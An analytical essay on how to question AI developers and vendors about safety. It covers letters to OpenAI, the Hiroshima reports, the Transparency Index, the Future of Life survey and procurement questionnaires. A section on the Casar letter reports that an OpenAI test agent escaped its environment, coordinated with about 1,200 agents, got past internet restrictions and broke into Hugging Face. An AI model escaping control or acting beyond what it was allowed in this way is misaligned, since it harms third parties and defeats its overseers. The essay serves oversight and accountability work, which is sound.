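In 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI what protocols it had "in place, or plan to put in place" to stop thieves or foreign adversaries from stealing a model. OpenAI could answer the "plan to" part with a list of intentions, and the whole question with a list of processes. It is better to ask about the most recent attempt to steal a model.

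> When did you last have an outside team try to steal this model's weights (the files needed to run a copy)? What access did the team start with, and how far did it get? How many of the weaknesses it found were still unfixed on 1 December? How many people can copy the weights without a second person's approval?

OpenAI states that it introduced "universal monitoring" for its model Astra, covering everything the model does and its written reasoning. This claim is more specific than the usual yes to "Do you monitor your models?", and one unmonitored run would disprove it, but it leaves out what the monitor catches. OpenAI also requires staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The question should ask for a record of how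 this rule has been applied.

> Last month, what share of this model's runs in training, testing and internal use did a monitor read in full? How often was monitoring off, and for how long? When you last planted bad behaviour to test the monitor, how much did it catch? How many of the alerts that staff could not dismiss within 30 minutes led to a pause?

Every developer will say it would delay an unsafe model. OpenAI goes a little further and says it will slow or stop work where the risk is unacceptable, "as we have done before". A questioner can ask OpenAI when it has done so.

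> Who can stop a release without anyone else's agreement? When did that person last do so, for which model, and for how long? When did someone last recommend a delay and lose the argument? What test result would stop your next release? Attach the document that specifies this result, dated before the test.

Few developers will answer all of these questions for a small customer. A hospital might ask only about misuse safeguards and changes after testing, and leave questions about the theft of model weights to a regulator.

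### Two letters to OpenAI

The five senators sent their letter in July 2024, and Senator Schatz's office (2024) published it. Nine of its twelve questions open as yes-or-no questions, and seven are about what OpenAI plans or will commit to.

The senators' first question let OpenAI avoid giving a percentage by answering yes. A year earlier, OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had at the time to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune (2024) then reported, citing about half a dozen sources, that the team set up for this work had never received that share. The senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour the promise. If so, it should describe its steps, and if not, it should state the percentage it was actually devoting to safety. NDTV reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said yes and added that the promise had always covered safety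 work across the company, not one team in particular. Without a figure for computing power used so far, or a definition of safety work, nobody outside could tell whether OpenAI was keeping even this broader promise.

Under Bull's rule, several other responses are easy to code:

- Question 2 asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent agreements that stop staff from criticising it. OpenAI confirmed this, except where the agreement bound both sides. That is a reply, and the exception makes it more informative.
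- Question 3 asked whether OpenAI would remove other terms that could punish critics, such as a power to stop them from selling their shares. OpenAI answered that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares. This is a dodge of the kind Rogers and Norton studied, since a former employee could keep the shares and still be unable to sell them.
- Question 4 asked whether staff had a way to raise concerns, and OpenAI described one. It did not say whether anyone had raised concerns about cybersecurity, which was question 4a.
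- Question 9 asked OpenAI to commit to giving US government agencies its next major model for testing before release. It made no such commitment.

Two years later, Representative Casar and other members of Congress wrote to OpenAI in much more specific terms. In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing had escaped from its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The letter, published by Casar's office (2026), has 23 numbered questions, about half of them with sub-questions, and asks for the logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August without the logs. Two days later, Casar (2026) sent back a list of what was missing, which covers parts of nine questions.

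| Question | What Casar says came back | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1h. What data did the models access, keep or expose? | No account of what became of the data and credentials they took | Omission |
| 4. How often did models reach the internet without permission? | A footnote about "earlier" activities in May and June, with no count | Admission without a number |
| 7. Will you guarantee no repeat, and hold back self-improving AI until you can? | Silence on both | Omission |
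| 8d. Describe each case in which someone or something had disconnected monitoring | Neither confirmed nor denied | Omission |
| 11. What risk level did you assign these models, when, and who decided? | Nothing | Omission |
| 12d. Provide the task prompt and scoring incentives | Two reports describe them, and neither releases them | Description instead of a document |
| 13. How often did internal models overstep their limits in the past year, and whom did you tell? | No count | Omission |
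| 18b. Have you found every unauthorised action, and how do you know? | Nothing | Omission |
| 21b. Have you told law enforcement or other agencies? | The reply names no agency | Unclear: "no" or "won't say" |

This list reflects Casar's own judgment, and he was dissatisfied with the answers. He introduced it with "These include", so the other fourteen questions may not have received full answers either. Still, most of the items are plain omissions, whereas several of the 2024 responses could pass for answers. Casar could describe each gap in a sentence or two because the August letter had already specified what an answer would contain. By contrast, explaining what was wrong with the 2024 answer about computing power takes a paragraph of history.

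The better wording still did not get the information out of OpenAI. The requests for yearly counts and for the risk classification were among those that failed, and Casar had no penalty to threaten. Some questions were also weak. Nobody can honestly guarantee that an incident will never recur, so a yes to question 7 would have been reassurance, and silence was arguably the better response. Question 21b should have offered "no agency" as an answer.

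OpenAI's reply also referred Casar to other documents, including its own technical account and an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Some of these contained real answers. According to Casar, the published reports show that about 1,200 agents coordinated with each other, that agents first got past OpenAI's internet restrictions on 26 May, and that OpenAI's systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July but the tests continued. However, the outside investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so their work could not settle what had happened in May. Someone who receives a link should therefore check whether the document covers the dates they asked about.

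### A model card made of questions

The same clauses could go into a document that developers fill in for all readers. *A Sketched Proposal for Interrogatory, Low-Friction Model Cards*, a rough draft that someone with an auditing background posted on a forum, applies this idea to model cards. It lists what a card must, should and can include.

A card must list at least three specific unsafe uses, each with a reason, and at least one context in which the model does worse than some baseline. Each performance claim must come with the version of the test data, the exact version of the test program, and a code that identifies the run. A card should also include one small test that readers can run. Outside confirmation of some claims is optional, as is a public score for completeness and candour. The estimated time is 4 to 10 hours for a first card, or 10 to 20 if the developer has to go back and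 break down its results by group, and about an hour for each update.

The requirement to name a context where the model does badly is the best idea in the draft, because a developer cannot satisfy it by praising the model. The identifying code is also useful, although a developer could run a test ten times and give the code for the best run. The draft is weakest on safety. A performance claim must specify the data, program and run, but the compulsory safety section requires only an "overview" of which risks the developer tested for, such as jailbreaks or cyberattacks, so a developer could complete it without reporting any failures. A completeness score could make this worse by rewarding developers for filling in every box. The GovAI Coalition already checks its FactSheets in a similar way.

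The proposal is only a sketch, and its machine-readable template and worked example are still to come. It ends with the question of how a developer that cared only about capabilities would game it. Such a developer could register the best of ten runs, or pick a trivial weakness for the compulsory bad context.

### What narrow questions miss

A precise question can get an accurate but useless answer. If a regulator asks how often models escaped during *testing*, a developer whose model escaped during *training* can truthfully write "zero". Adding more categories helps, but a case may still fit none of them.

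A better defence is to pair each group of narrow questions with an open one. Casar's last question, "What does OpenAI still not know about the Hugging Face incident?", is a good model. A buyer could ask, "What do you know about this product that would worry us and that your answers above leave out?" On its own, this would mostly produce reassurance. It becomes more useful when a named officer signs the answer, because if the training escape comes to light later, "nothing" will have been a false answer, even though "zero" was a true answer to the narrow question.

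After a few rounds, developers' lawyers will have a prepared answer to every question. An asker can keep a small core of fixed questions, so that answers remain comparable from year to year, and rotate the rest. After the replies arrive, the asker can also pick one claim at random and request everything behind it, including the raw results, the dates, and the emails approving the test. A developer that cannot predict which claim will be picked has to keep evidence for all of them. However, vendors who faced different questions are harder to compare, and a losing bidder may complain of unfairness. A public buyer should probably announce the random check in advance and apply it to everyone.

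Some details are dangerous or commercially valuable. Gow and colleagues found that managers were less likely to answer questions about products, especially where competition was stronger. For these details, the asker can request a confidential annex and a short public entry that gives the annex's subject and date, who has read it, and whether they agreed with the public summary. For example, the annex can contain a working jailbreak while the public answer still gives the number of jailbreaks that succeeded. A small buyer with nobody qualified to read an annex could accept the opinion of an outside evaluator who has read it.

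Signatures also have a drawback, because they make people careful. Gow and colleagues found that firms were generally more forthcoming before raising money from investors. But they were less likely to answer questions about future performance shortly before selling shares or bonds, when the legal risk of a wrong statement was higher. A named officer at an AI developer might likewise refuse to promise anything about the next model. Asking about the past, such as how many failures occurred last month, avoids part of the problem because the answer requires no forecast.

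## Putting the same questions to many developers: what three exercises obtained

Suppose a developer says that outside experts had more than two weeks to test its model. A buyer who has asked only that developer can't tell whether that is long or short. Putting the same question to several developers lets the buyer compare their answers and see which of them won't answer.

Since 2023, three groups have each put one set of questions to many AI developers, in very different formats. The G7 countries let companies answer open questions at any length, on a form that the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) designed and runs. A team of university researchers listed 100 pieces of information and gave each company a point for every one it made public. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, mostly asked companies multiple-choice questions.

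### Open questions: the Hiroshima reports

In 2023, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 countries adopted a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. They later asked the OECD for a way to monitor who follows it. The OECD's form, which opened in February 2025, has 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from risk assessment to the labelling of AI-generated content. Companies can write as much or as little as they like, and nobody checks whether the answers are true.

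*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, examined the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. The reports range from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen describe company-wide practices, ten mix company policy with material on particular models, and only one is mainly about specific models. Eight organisations wrote as AI developers, six as users of other companies' AI, and the rest as both or in some other role.

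One of the form's official aims was to make companies comparable. But one supplier may describe its general policy on testing while another describes tests of a single model. Neither has evaded a question, yet a buyer who reads both reports still can't tell which supplier tests more. Some companies told the OECD that they hadn't known which kind of answer it wanted.

About a third of the reports rely heavily on links. Some organisations used them to add detail, but others used them in place of an answer. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company can later change or delete the linked page, so a reader may be unable to tell what changed between two years' reports.

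The wording of the questions explains part of this. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", and companies replied that they did. On privacy, for instance, they tended to say that they had policies but said little about how they hide personal details in training data. Most did not separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. They described red-teaming but rarely gave an error rate. The replies included several of the non-answers from the hospital example (a policy instead of its record, a link, an intention), and companies could give them without dodging the questions.

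The companies that train large general-purpose models could have given the most detail, but Bogen and colleagues suspect they gave less than they could because so many people read what they write. Some wrote at length about governance but were vague about how their policies work in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers that pointed to system cards and safety frameworks. Established technology companies that sell to businesses wrote more technical reports. Smaller developers often described their testing in detail but said little about who makes decisions, and some included advertising.

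The companies may have gained more than their readers did. Filling in the form can help an organisation settle who is responsible for what, find gaps and combine scattered policies. That could make its products safer, though an outsider can't see any such improvement in the finished report. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies explain how their processes have changed, whether or not the form was the reason. This would probably be a better question than most of the existing 39, because an auditor can look up a dated change to a named procedure.

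They also suggest follow-up questions to draw out detail, such as whether a report explains how the company ranks risks, rather than just stating that it has a method, and whether it discusses the independence of safety teams or oversight by the board. These questions would help, but a careless company can discuss board oversight for several pages without saying whether the board has ever delayed a release.

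Stricter questions might meet resistance. When University of Tokyo researchers interviewed participants in the first round and proposed ranking or scoring the reports, the proposal drew objections. As Bogen and colleagues note, a company has little reason to want a comparison that exposes its gaps. Although the form was lenient, fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop it submitted a report.

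The OECD's first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), drew on 20 of the reports. The OECD counts 25 reports in the first round, one more than Brookings did. A second round is now under way. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, Version 2.0 of the form should attract a wider range of organisations, and the next analysis will use reports received by 1 September 2026. A wider range will make comparison harder still, unless the OECD also separates the questions for developers from those for everyone else, as the Brookings review recommended.

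### Questions with a pass mark: the Transparency Index

The university team took nearly the opposite approach. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third round of an exercise that began in 2023. Each of its 100 indicators comes with a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good enough answer. Two team members score every indicator separately and then settle any disagreements. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 scores before discussing them, so a company's result depended little on who did the scoring.

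Writing a pass mark does not guarantee a useful answer. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities," and the team came to think that an answer as broad as "text generation" was worthless. The company now has to list the abilities that it specifically trained for in the later stages of training. The team rewrote most of the index in this spirit for 2025. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and 9 stayed the same. Four of the changes would suit almost any questionnaire:

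- **The five largest.** On some topics the team used to ask about everything, such as every source of training data, and companies disclosed nothing. It now asks for the top five sources by volume and doesn't quibble about how the company ranked them. A company can no longer object that a complete list is impossible, although it can still leave an awkward source in sixth place.
- **Reproducibility.** A company that says outsiders can repeat its tests must have published the code and the prompts. Anyone can check whether these exist.
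- **Overlap between training and testing.** The team asks whether the company measured how much of a test was already in the model's training data. A model that has seen a test's harmful requests may refuse those and comply with new ones. No company disclosed this adequately.
- **"We don't know, but they do."** A company that trains its models in someone else's data centre may not know how much energy it used. It now earns the point if it says so and names the supplier that knows. For a hospital buying from a vendor that licenses its model, an answer like this at least gives the name of the next company to ask.

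A drawback of the last rule is that a company can earn points for never having asked its supplier. In a purchase, the buyer can also require the vendor to ask the supplier and pass on the reply.

### What companies disclosed when someone asked

The first two rounds come close to an experiment. In 2023 the team scored 10 companies on what they had already published, and the average was 37 out of 100. In 2024 it kept the same indicators but asked companies to write reports that addressed each one. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58. Each company disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. At AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, about half of the points came from this new information.

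Some of the new disclosures were substantial. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power and what hardware they had used to train their main models. Others explained how they enforce their rules for users. Companies had been willing to release this information, but did so only after a specific request and a public score. Asking led to the new disclosures, but it doesn't explain the whole rise from 37 to 58, because the set of companies also changed between the rounds.

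Asking twice also helped. The team sends each company its provisional score, with reasons, and invites a response. In 2025 companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised their scores by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average score. A buyer could likewise return a poorly answered questionnaire, with a note on each answer that fell short, before making a decision.

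The points measure only disclosure. A company could earn one by clearly describing a poor safeguard, and the team cannot check most of what companies tell it. Many indicators, such as water use or the largest government customers, have little to do with safety. IBM's score of 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, is good evidence that IBM answers questions but weak evidence that its models are safe. Someone choosing a vendor should ignore the total and read the vendor's answers on risk tests and outside evaluators.

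### Why the average fell in 2025

The average dropped from 58 to about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues present this as a reversal of earlier progress. They may be right, but the team had changed the indicators and the set of companies, and fewer companies had written their own reports.

Adding Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which were not in the 2024 round, accounts for roughly half of the 17-point fall. Midjourney and xAI scored only 14 each, while the published figures imply that the nine companies other than these four averaged about 49. The other half of the fall comes from a combination of harder indicators, the departure of some 2024 participants and real loss of openness.

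The harder indicators can't explain all of what remains, because companies that faced the same indicators fared so differently. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral didn't write its own report in 2025, so the team had to work from public documents, which tends to produce a lower score. But Anthropic didn't write one either and lost only 5 points, while Meta's score halved even though it did write one.

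IBM scored 95, so a company can satisfy nearly all of the new indicators, but this may be harder for some companies than for others. A company competing to build the most capable model has more to lose by describing its training data, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for data, computing power and other inputs.

There is also some direct evidence of companies disclosing less. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave figures for the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model. In 2025 it gave none, though the team still asked for all three. Cases like this are better evidence of a decline than the averages are, because nine unchanged indicators are too few to measure a trend with any confidence.

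### Questions with options: the Future of Life survey

The survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has 34 questions, and most offer a set of answers with room to explain. Sixteen are about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before release, three about companies' own use of their models, and nine about other safety practices. The institute sent the survey to nine companies in April 2026 and published the replies in July. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai responded.

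Several of them chose unflattering answers. The institute asked whether companies had a written policy of telling outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk, even if it will never release the model. OpenAI chose the answer that "there is no written requirement to notify any external body." Google DeepMind chose "Other" and quoted its safety framework, under which it *aims* to share relevant information with governments where this would help safety. Google DeepMind's answer sounds better, but OpenAI's is more useful to a regulator that wants such warnings. OpenAI's answer makes clear that the regulator can't count on company policy to provide them, whereas Google DeepMind's leaves this uncertain.

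Another question was whether outside safety tests had finished before many teams inside the company started using the model. Meta said they had. OpenAI said they finished afterward, the same answer it gave in the institute's 2025 survey. Z.ai said it had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous capabilities before release and had not published a safety framework. One company admitted that its risk rules were less strict for internal use than for public release.

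On whistleblowing, the institute listed five kinds of concern and asked which ones each company's policy explicitly covers. OpenAI ticked four. It did not tick misleading statements to regulators, the public or evaluators about what its AI can do, which two other companies did. An OpenAI employee with that concern might still be protected under another heading, such as breaches of the law. But if the question had been open-ended, OpenAI would have been very unlikely to mention that this category was missing.

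Fixed options also make ordinary answers easy to compare. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said that the longest continuous access they gave any outside tester was more than two weeks, though the options went up to more than five. A buyer who hears "two weeks" from a smaller developer therefore knows that it roughly matches two of the leading ones.

### Where companies wrote a paragraph instead

Developers most often avoided the listed answers by choosing "Other". OpenAI did this when asked which of four levels of safety testing it requires before a model goes into wide internal use. It wrote that internal use becomes a "meaningful surface to consider" as models get better at hacking, that it was accelerating its work on safeguards, and that it monitors its internal coding agents. The monitoring claim gives some information, but OpenAI didn't say what tests a model must pass before staff can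 use it. When the next question offered a list of safeguards to tick, OpenAI referred the institute back to the same answer.

Another company did tick boxes, claiming four safeguards, including live monitoring and keeping logs for at least 30 days. It conspicuously did not tick the box for restricting staff access to "helpful-only" models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

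A written answer can be more informative than a tick, though. The institute listed five elements of an emergency response, including a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and a full live drill in the past year. Z.ai ticked all five but gave no evidence. OpenAI wrote several paragraphs and described a real case, which outsiders can confirm, in which it withdrew a 2025 update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. It didn't mention a drill or a 12-hour limit, so a careful reader would credit it with one element and ask about the rest. Anthropic only linked to its policies.

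In other cases, the explanation in the text box showed that a tick overstated the company's policy. OpenAI ticked the statement that outside evaluators may publish without its approval once a model is released. Its explanation says that this applies to tests they run on the released model, and that results from before the release need its approval. The pre-release results are usually the ones that matter, because they are available while OpenAI can still delay the launch.

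Google DeepMind did something similar when asked whether it had released the same version that went through its final safety tests. It chose the answer that it had changed the model after the tests and described all the changes in its documentation. In the text box, it added that the summary in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention the changes, which it called "very minor". It pointed to a fuller report on an earlier model, 3.0 Pro, as an example of the detail it normally gives. Without the text box, a reader would have assumed that the documentation for 3.1 Pro described all the changes.

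A list can give readers more information than an assurance, as the answers about testers' independence show. OpenAI named the evaluators with which it had no financial ties: the American and British government institutes and METR. Its list of testers also includes Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, so readers can tell whose findings to treat with a little more care. Google DeepMind said that it vets each tester to ensure independence and that its payments don't depend on the results, but it didn't separate testers with ties from those without.

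### Blanks, skips and mistakes in the tables

The instructions told companies that they could skip any question that was difficult or "inconvenient" to answer. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both had outside testers, but neither said whether the tests had finished before wide internal use, and the published table leaves their cells empty. An empty cell draws much less attention than OpenAI's answer of "after", so OpenAI was in effect penalised for its candour. The institute could easily fix this by printing "did not answer" in every blank.

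Some follow-up questions also went unanswered. Anthropic and Meta both said that they had "substantially implemented" their safety frameworks. That option came with a request to name the parts not yet in place and say when they would be, but neither company named any. Google DeepMind and Z.ai each said that their whistleblowing policies had not changed since the previous year, which let them skip most of the 16 questions on the subject. Readers have to find the older survey to learn about those policies.

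The institute introduced errors into the published tables. In OpenAI's column, the answer on whether it released the version it had tested refers to Gemini 3.1 Pro and repeats Google DeepMind's text word for word, so OpenAI's own answer is missing. A summary elsewhere in the index says that only OpenAI disclosed the timing of its outside tests, although the table includes Meta's answer. The survey also listed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the current top models, but the companies already had newer ones and answered about those. Anyone who plans to quote one of these answers in a negotiation should check the original table first and ideally ask the company to confirm the answer.

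The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so a falsely ticked option could go undetected for years. Still, most of the options are specific enough that a leaked document, an evaluator's account or a former employee could expose a false answer.

### Who takes part

The three exercises reached an overlapping set of companies. The table covers the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index.

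| Developer | Hiroshima report | Own report for the 2025 Transparency Index | 2026 Future of Life survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |
| Mistral | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |

The three Chinese companies are based outside the G7, which gives them less reason to report to a G7 scheme. Mistral is based in France, a G7 member, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. xAI answered the Future of Life Institute in earlier years but stopped in 2026.

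Not every "No" is a bad sign. Anthropic wrote no report for the Transparency Index, but when the Index team searched its public documents, they found everything that OpenAI disclosed except a public reward scheme for finding flaws and a policy on deleting data, and a good deal more besides. xAI also wrote no report, and it scored 14 points after the same search. Under the theory of silence, an asker should assume the worst about missing information, but they should first check that it isn't just missing from the form.

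The three exercises also differ in how they handle companies that decline. A company that declines doesn't appear among the Hiroshima reports, while the Future of Life Institute's panel grades it anyway, on public evidence. In 2025 the Transparency Index team scored six companies that had not written reports, but Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined and received no score.

That year, 7 of the 23 companies the team approached wrote reports, down from 14 the year before. One said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. A third said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, but IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which took the top three places, all sell mainly to businesses. The stricter indicators may have put some companies off. If so, the team got better answers but from fewer companies, and may well have lost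 those with the most to hide.

Rankings seem to motivate large companies only up to a point. In the 2025 index, the team scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) landed in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for answering its survey, but it also grades them on whether they endorsed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so a company that opposes such a ban may not want to take part.

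### Combining the designs

An asker can take the best part of each exercise. A fixed option gets the admission, and a demand for dates or documents, as in the stricter indicators, makes it checkable. An open box at the end catches whatever the options missed, provided that the company can't use it instead of choosing. Here is how the question about the timing of outside tests might look:

> Had outside organisations finished testing this version for dangerous capabilities before more than one team used it for ordinary work? Choose one: all had finished; some had; none had; nobody outside tested it; we decline to say. Then give the version's identifier, the date each organisation finished and the date that ordinary use began. You may add an explanation, but we will publish your choice beside it.

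A company that falsely chose "all had finished" would also have to invent a date, which the evaluator would know was wrong. A company that didn't want to answer would have to say so, and its refusal would be as visible as OpenAI's "after" was.

The 2025 Transparency Index took its team a year, and companies had four to six weeks to write their reports. No hospital or town council can run an exercise on that scale. But an AI agent can now do much of the searching. In 2025 the team tried one on the public documents of the six companies that hadn't written reports. For the average company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators, and missed what they had found on 8. People still had to discard results that only looked relevant. A buyer could use an agent to fill in as much of its questionnaire as possible before contacting the vendor, and then ask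 only about the gaps.

A customer can also reuse answers that companies have already given in public. A hospital negotiating with OpenAI could write, "In 2026 you told the Future of Life Institute that outside tests of your model finished after wide internal use. Is that still true of the version you are offering us, and what were the dates?" OpenAI has already made the awkward admission, so it would gain little by being vague now.

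## Buying: procurement questionnaires and the contract behind them

The GovAI Coalition grew out of San José's difficulty getting vendors to tell its privacy staff how their products used data, according to the city's *Government AI Coalition* page. Staff at other agencies had the same complaint, and about 50 agencies met in November 2023 to work together. They published the FactSheet the following March. The coalition compared it to the "nutrition facts" on food and expected it to give agencies the technical information they need to evaluate a product.

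### What vendors wrote on 39 FactSheets

Kuehnert and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, examined whether it does. They read 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers also scored the answers on a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, where 1 meant little or no relevant information, 2 meant partial information and 3 meant specifics.

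Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 scoring a 3. On training data, 22 scored a 1, ten scored a 2, and only seven scored a 3. One vendor that scored a 1 said its model was trained on "tens of thousands of images". Another mentioned "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", which would fit almost any model. A vendor that scored a 2 said its permit-review tool was trained on past project files but did not say which towns the files came from.

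Twenty-one vendors reported no performance results, and 18 of those named or mentioned a metric without giving a number. (Elsewhere, the paper says that 22 vendors got the lowest score for evaluation.) Two vendors' answers about internal chatbots, and the scale's requirements for a 3, show what separates the scores:

- **Score 1:** the system "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests".
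- **Score 2:** the vendor measured how often answers were correct and to the point, got 79.5%, and was aiming for 90%.
- **Score 3:** the vendor would also have had to say how it ran the test, who ran it, and when it would test again. None of the 39 did.

The 79.5% is the kind of figure a buyer wants, since a vendor inventing one would probably have chosen a number that met its own target. But nobody outside the company could repeat the test without knowing the questions. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so buyers couldn't compare products either. Some answered the performance question with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time it takes to write a report. A police department might care about that, but it would also need to know how many of the reports were wrong.

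These scores measure how much vendors disclosed, so a vendor with a 1 may still have an excellent product. The researchers looked for each kind of information only under the questions most likely to produce it, so they could have missed details that a vendor gave elsewhere. But these vendors had all chosen to take part in a scheme built around disclosure, so vendors across the market may well disclose less.

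### Why the answers were so thin

Vendors treat the coalition's public registry, which buyers can search, as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Vendors also have to submit a FactSheet to join the coalition or sell to its members. This gives them a reason to fill in the form but not to fill it in well, because the coalition mostly checks for completeness and a vague answer is enough to pass.

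Vendors also worried about the law and their competitors. Public records laws can force an agency to release what a vendor tells it, and small firms often have no legal department to advise them. "Everything's FOIAed," one vendor said, referring to the US Freedom of Information Act. Another called the company's methods "our edge". This is a good explanation for leaving out the details of a prompt or a training technique. It explains missing test results less well, because an error rate reveals very little about how a product works. Some vendors probably had bad results and others had none, and a reader of the FactSheets can't tell which.

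Agencies don't always reward a better answer. One official told researchers, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know only how a product would solve the problem. Others wanted detail on training data but admitted their agency might not be able to interpret it. Many agencies fall back on security certificates, which offer some evidence of how a company protects its systems but not of whether its chatbot gives correct answers.

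The form may have made this worse. An early version, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, comes with a sample completed by a fictional vendor. One question asks whether anyone has studied the system's bias or accuracy, and tells the vendor to include the methodology and results. The sample answer is "Yes. Results from the third-party study can be provided upon request." Another question asks how the city can report problems. The fictional vendor sells software that classifies audio clips, but it answers that its web portal has reports on "transit performance". Vendors who followed the sample would have learned that non-answers were acceptable. The sample also has some good answers, including an admission that nobody had evaluated one likely source of bias.

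### Is a weak answer still a useful start?

Kuehnert and colleagues think agencies should keep using the FactSheet as a way to begin a relationship in which vendors disclose more over time. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", an agency can ask who the reviewers are and what they check. One official described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew that the question wasn't a trap.

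This is plausible, and it corrects part of the theory of silence, under which buyers should assume the worst about any gap. A buyer that punishes every imperfect answer will teach vendors to write polished ones. It would do better to be lenient with a vendor that admits it hasn't measured something and reserve suspicion for one that still won't answer after a second request.

But the evidence for the benefits of dialogue comes from interviews with people who had chosen to take part. The researchers did not track purchases to see whether vendors later gave better answers, or whether any agency changed its mind as a result. Dialogue may also make it harder for an agency to reject a vendor it has spent three months getting to know, and what a salesperson says on a call may never reach the contract. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone, and suggest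 that agencies add audits, pilots and tests.

### Three questionnaires compared

Two newer sets of questions fill some of the FactSheet's gaps. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, sends vendors the 53 questions in its *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025). GovRAMP's *Asking Your Providers About AI* (2026) is a short guide for governments that buy cloud products. Vendors often add AI to these products through routine updates. The table compares both sets with the early FactSheet.

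| Subject | FactSheet | ACLU | GovRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Functions, intended field, default settings | Proper and improper uses, if no model card or similar document covers them | Which features use AI |
| Training data | Sources, and whether the vendor obtained them legally | Eleven questions, from languages to the working conditions of annotators | Not asked |
| Accuracy | Metrics and current results | Copies of all documents on accuracy, and the metrics used | Not asked |
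| Weaknesses | Conditions that make errors more likely | Copies of documents on made-up output | Known risks and limitations |
| Studies and tests | Whether a study exists, and whether the city can read it | Copies, who did the work, their financial ties, the timing, and what changed afterwards | Not asked |
| Source of the model | General type only | Who developed the system and its parts, if no document covers this | Who supplies the model, which one it is, and where it runs |
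| Buyer's data | Not asked directly | Whether the vendor will guarantee by contract not to train on it without consent | Training, retention, deletion, and who protects it at each point |
| Model updates | Frequency, and whether users can keep the old version | Not asked | Notice period, what triggers a notice, delay and rollback |
| Power to act | Whether people can override outputs | Not asked | Whether the AI can take actions, and whether a person must confirm them |
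| Past incidents | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |

The best question in the ACLU's questionnaire is whether the vendor changed anything as a result of each evaluation. A careless vendor can truthfully say it ran a test, but to answer this question it would have to invent a change or admit it made none. Making no changes is fine if the test found nothing wrong, so the buyer has to read the test as well. The ACLU also repeatedly asks for copies of documents or an explanation of why the vendor can't provide them, which makes a refusal easy to spot. The questionnaire's weakness is that it is long enough for a vendor to put most of its effort into copyright and carbon emissions and have little left for safety.

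GovRAMP's guide is strongest on data and updates. It sensibly advises the buyer to bring its security, privacy, legal and purchasing staff to the meeting, and the vendor to bring an engineer who knows how the AI works rather than a salesperson. But none of its questions calls for a test result. The guide also suggests requesting existing documents, such as a model card or a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 (a standard for how organisations manage AI), instead of sending another form. This saves both sides time, but a management certificate doesn't show how often a product used in a hospital gets a dose wrong.

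A buyer could build a decent short list of questions from all three by taking the one about conditions in which the product performs poorly from the FactSheet, the ones about evaluations from the ACLU, and the ones about data and updates from GovRAMP. The buyer would still have to add two questions missing from all three, one about how often the product has caused harm or acted outside its limits and one about which version the vendor tested.

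### From questions to a purchase

Buyers should start asking questions before they draw up a shortlist, while every vendor is still competing for the sale, because it may be too late after the purchase. Kuehnert and colleagues cite Brauneis and Goodman, who sent open-records requests to 42 US agencies and found that the agencies lacked basic information about AI systems they were already using. A sensible compromise is to ask every bidder about five questions and save the longer list of questions for the two or three finalists. Public buyers usually have to announce in advance that the answers will count.

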